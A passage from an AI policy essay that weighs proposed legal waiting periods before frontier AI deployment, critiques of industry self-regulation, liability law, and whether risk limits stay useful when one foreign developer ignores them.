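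Lifland's group estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car near a cliff in fog, which needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

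Others object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic reception outside the company. A leading company could benefit from a rule that froze everyone's position, which is a reason for an independent body to write the rule but doesn't show that a shared limit is a bad idea. Amodei also wants existing liability law to remain in force, so that a company could comply with every AI regulation and still be liable for failing to take reasonable care. The court in the *T.J. Hooper* case similarly reasoned that following industry custom doesn't rule out negligence.

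The replacement argument can also be made about countries. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

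A limit that leaves out one country can still be worth having. Suppose six developers keep their combined risk to 1 per cent a year, while a seventh, abroad, ignores the limit and adds another 1 per cent. The total is then about 2 per cent a year, compared with 6.8 per cent if all seven were unrestricted and each added 1 per cent. The limit would fail to reduce the total only if the seventh developer's risk rose to about 5.9 per cent or more.
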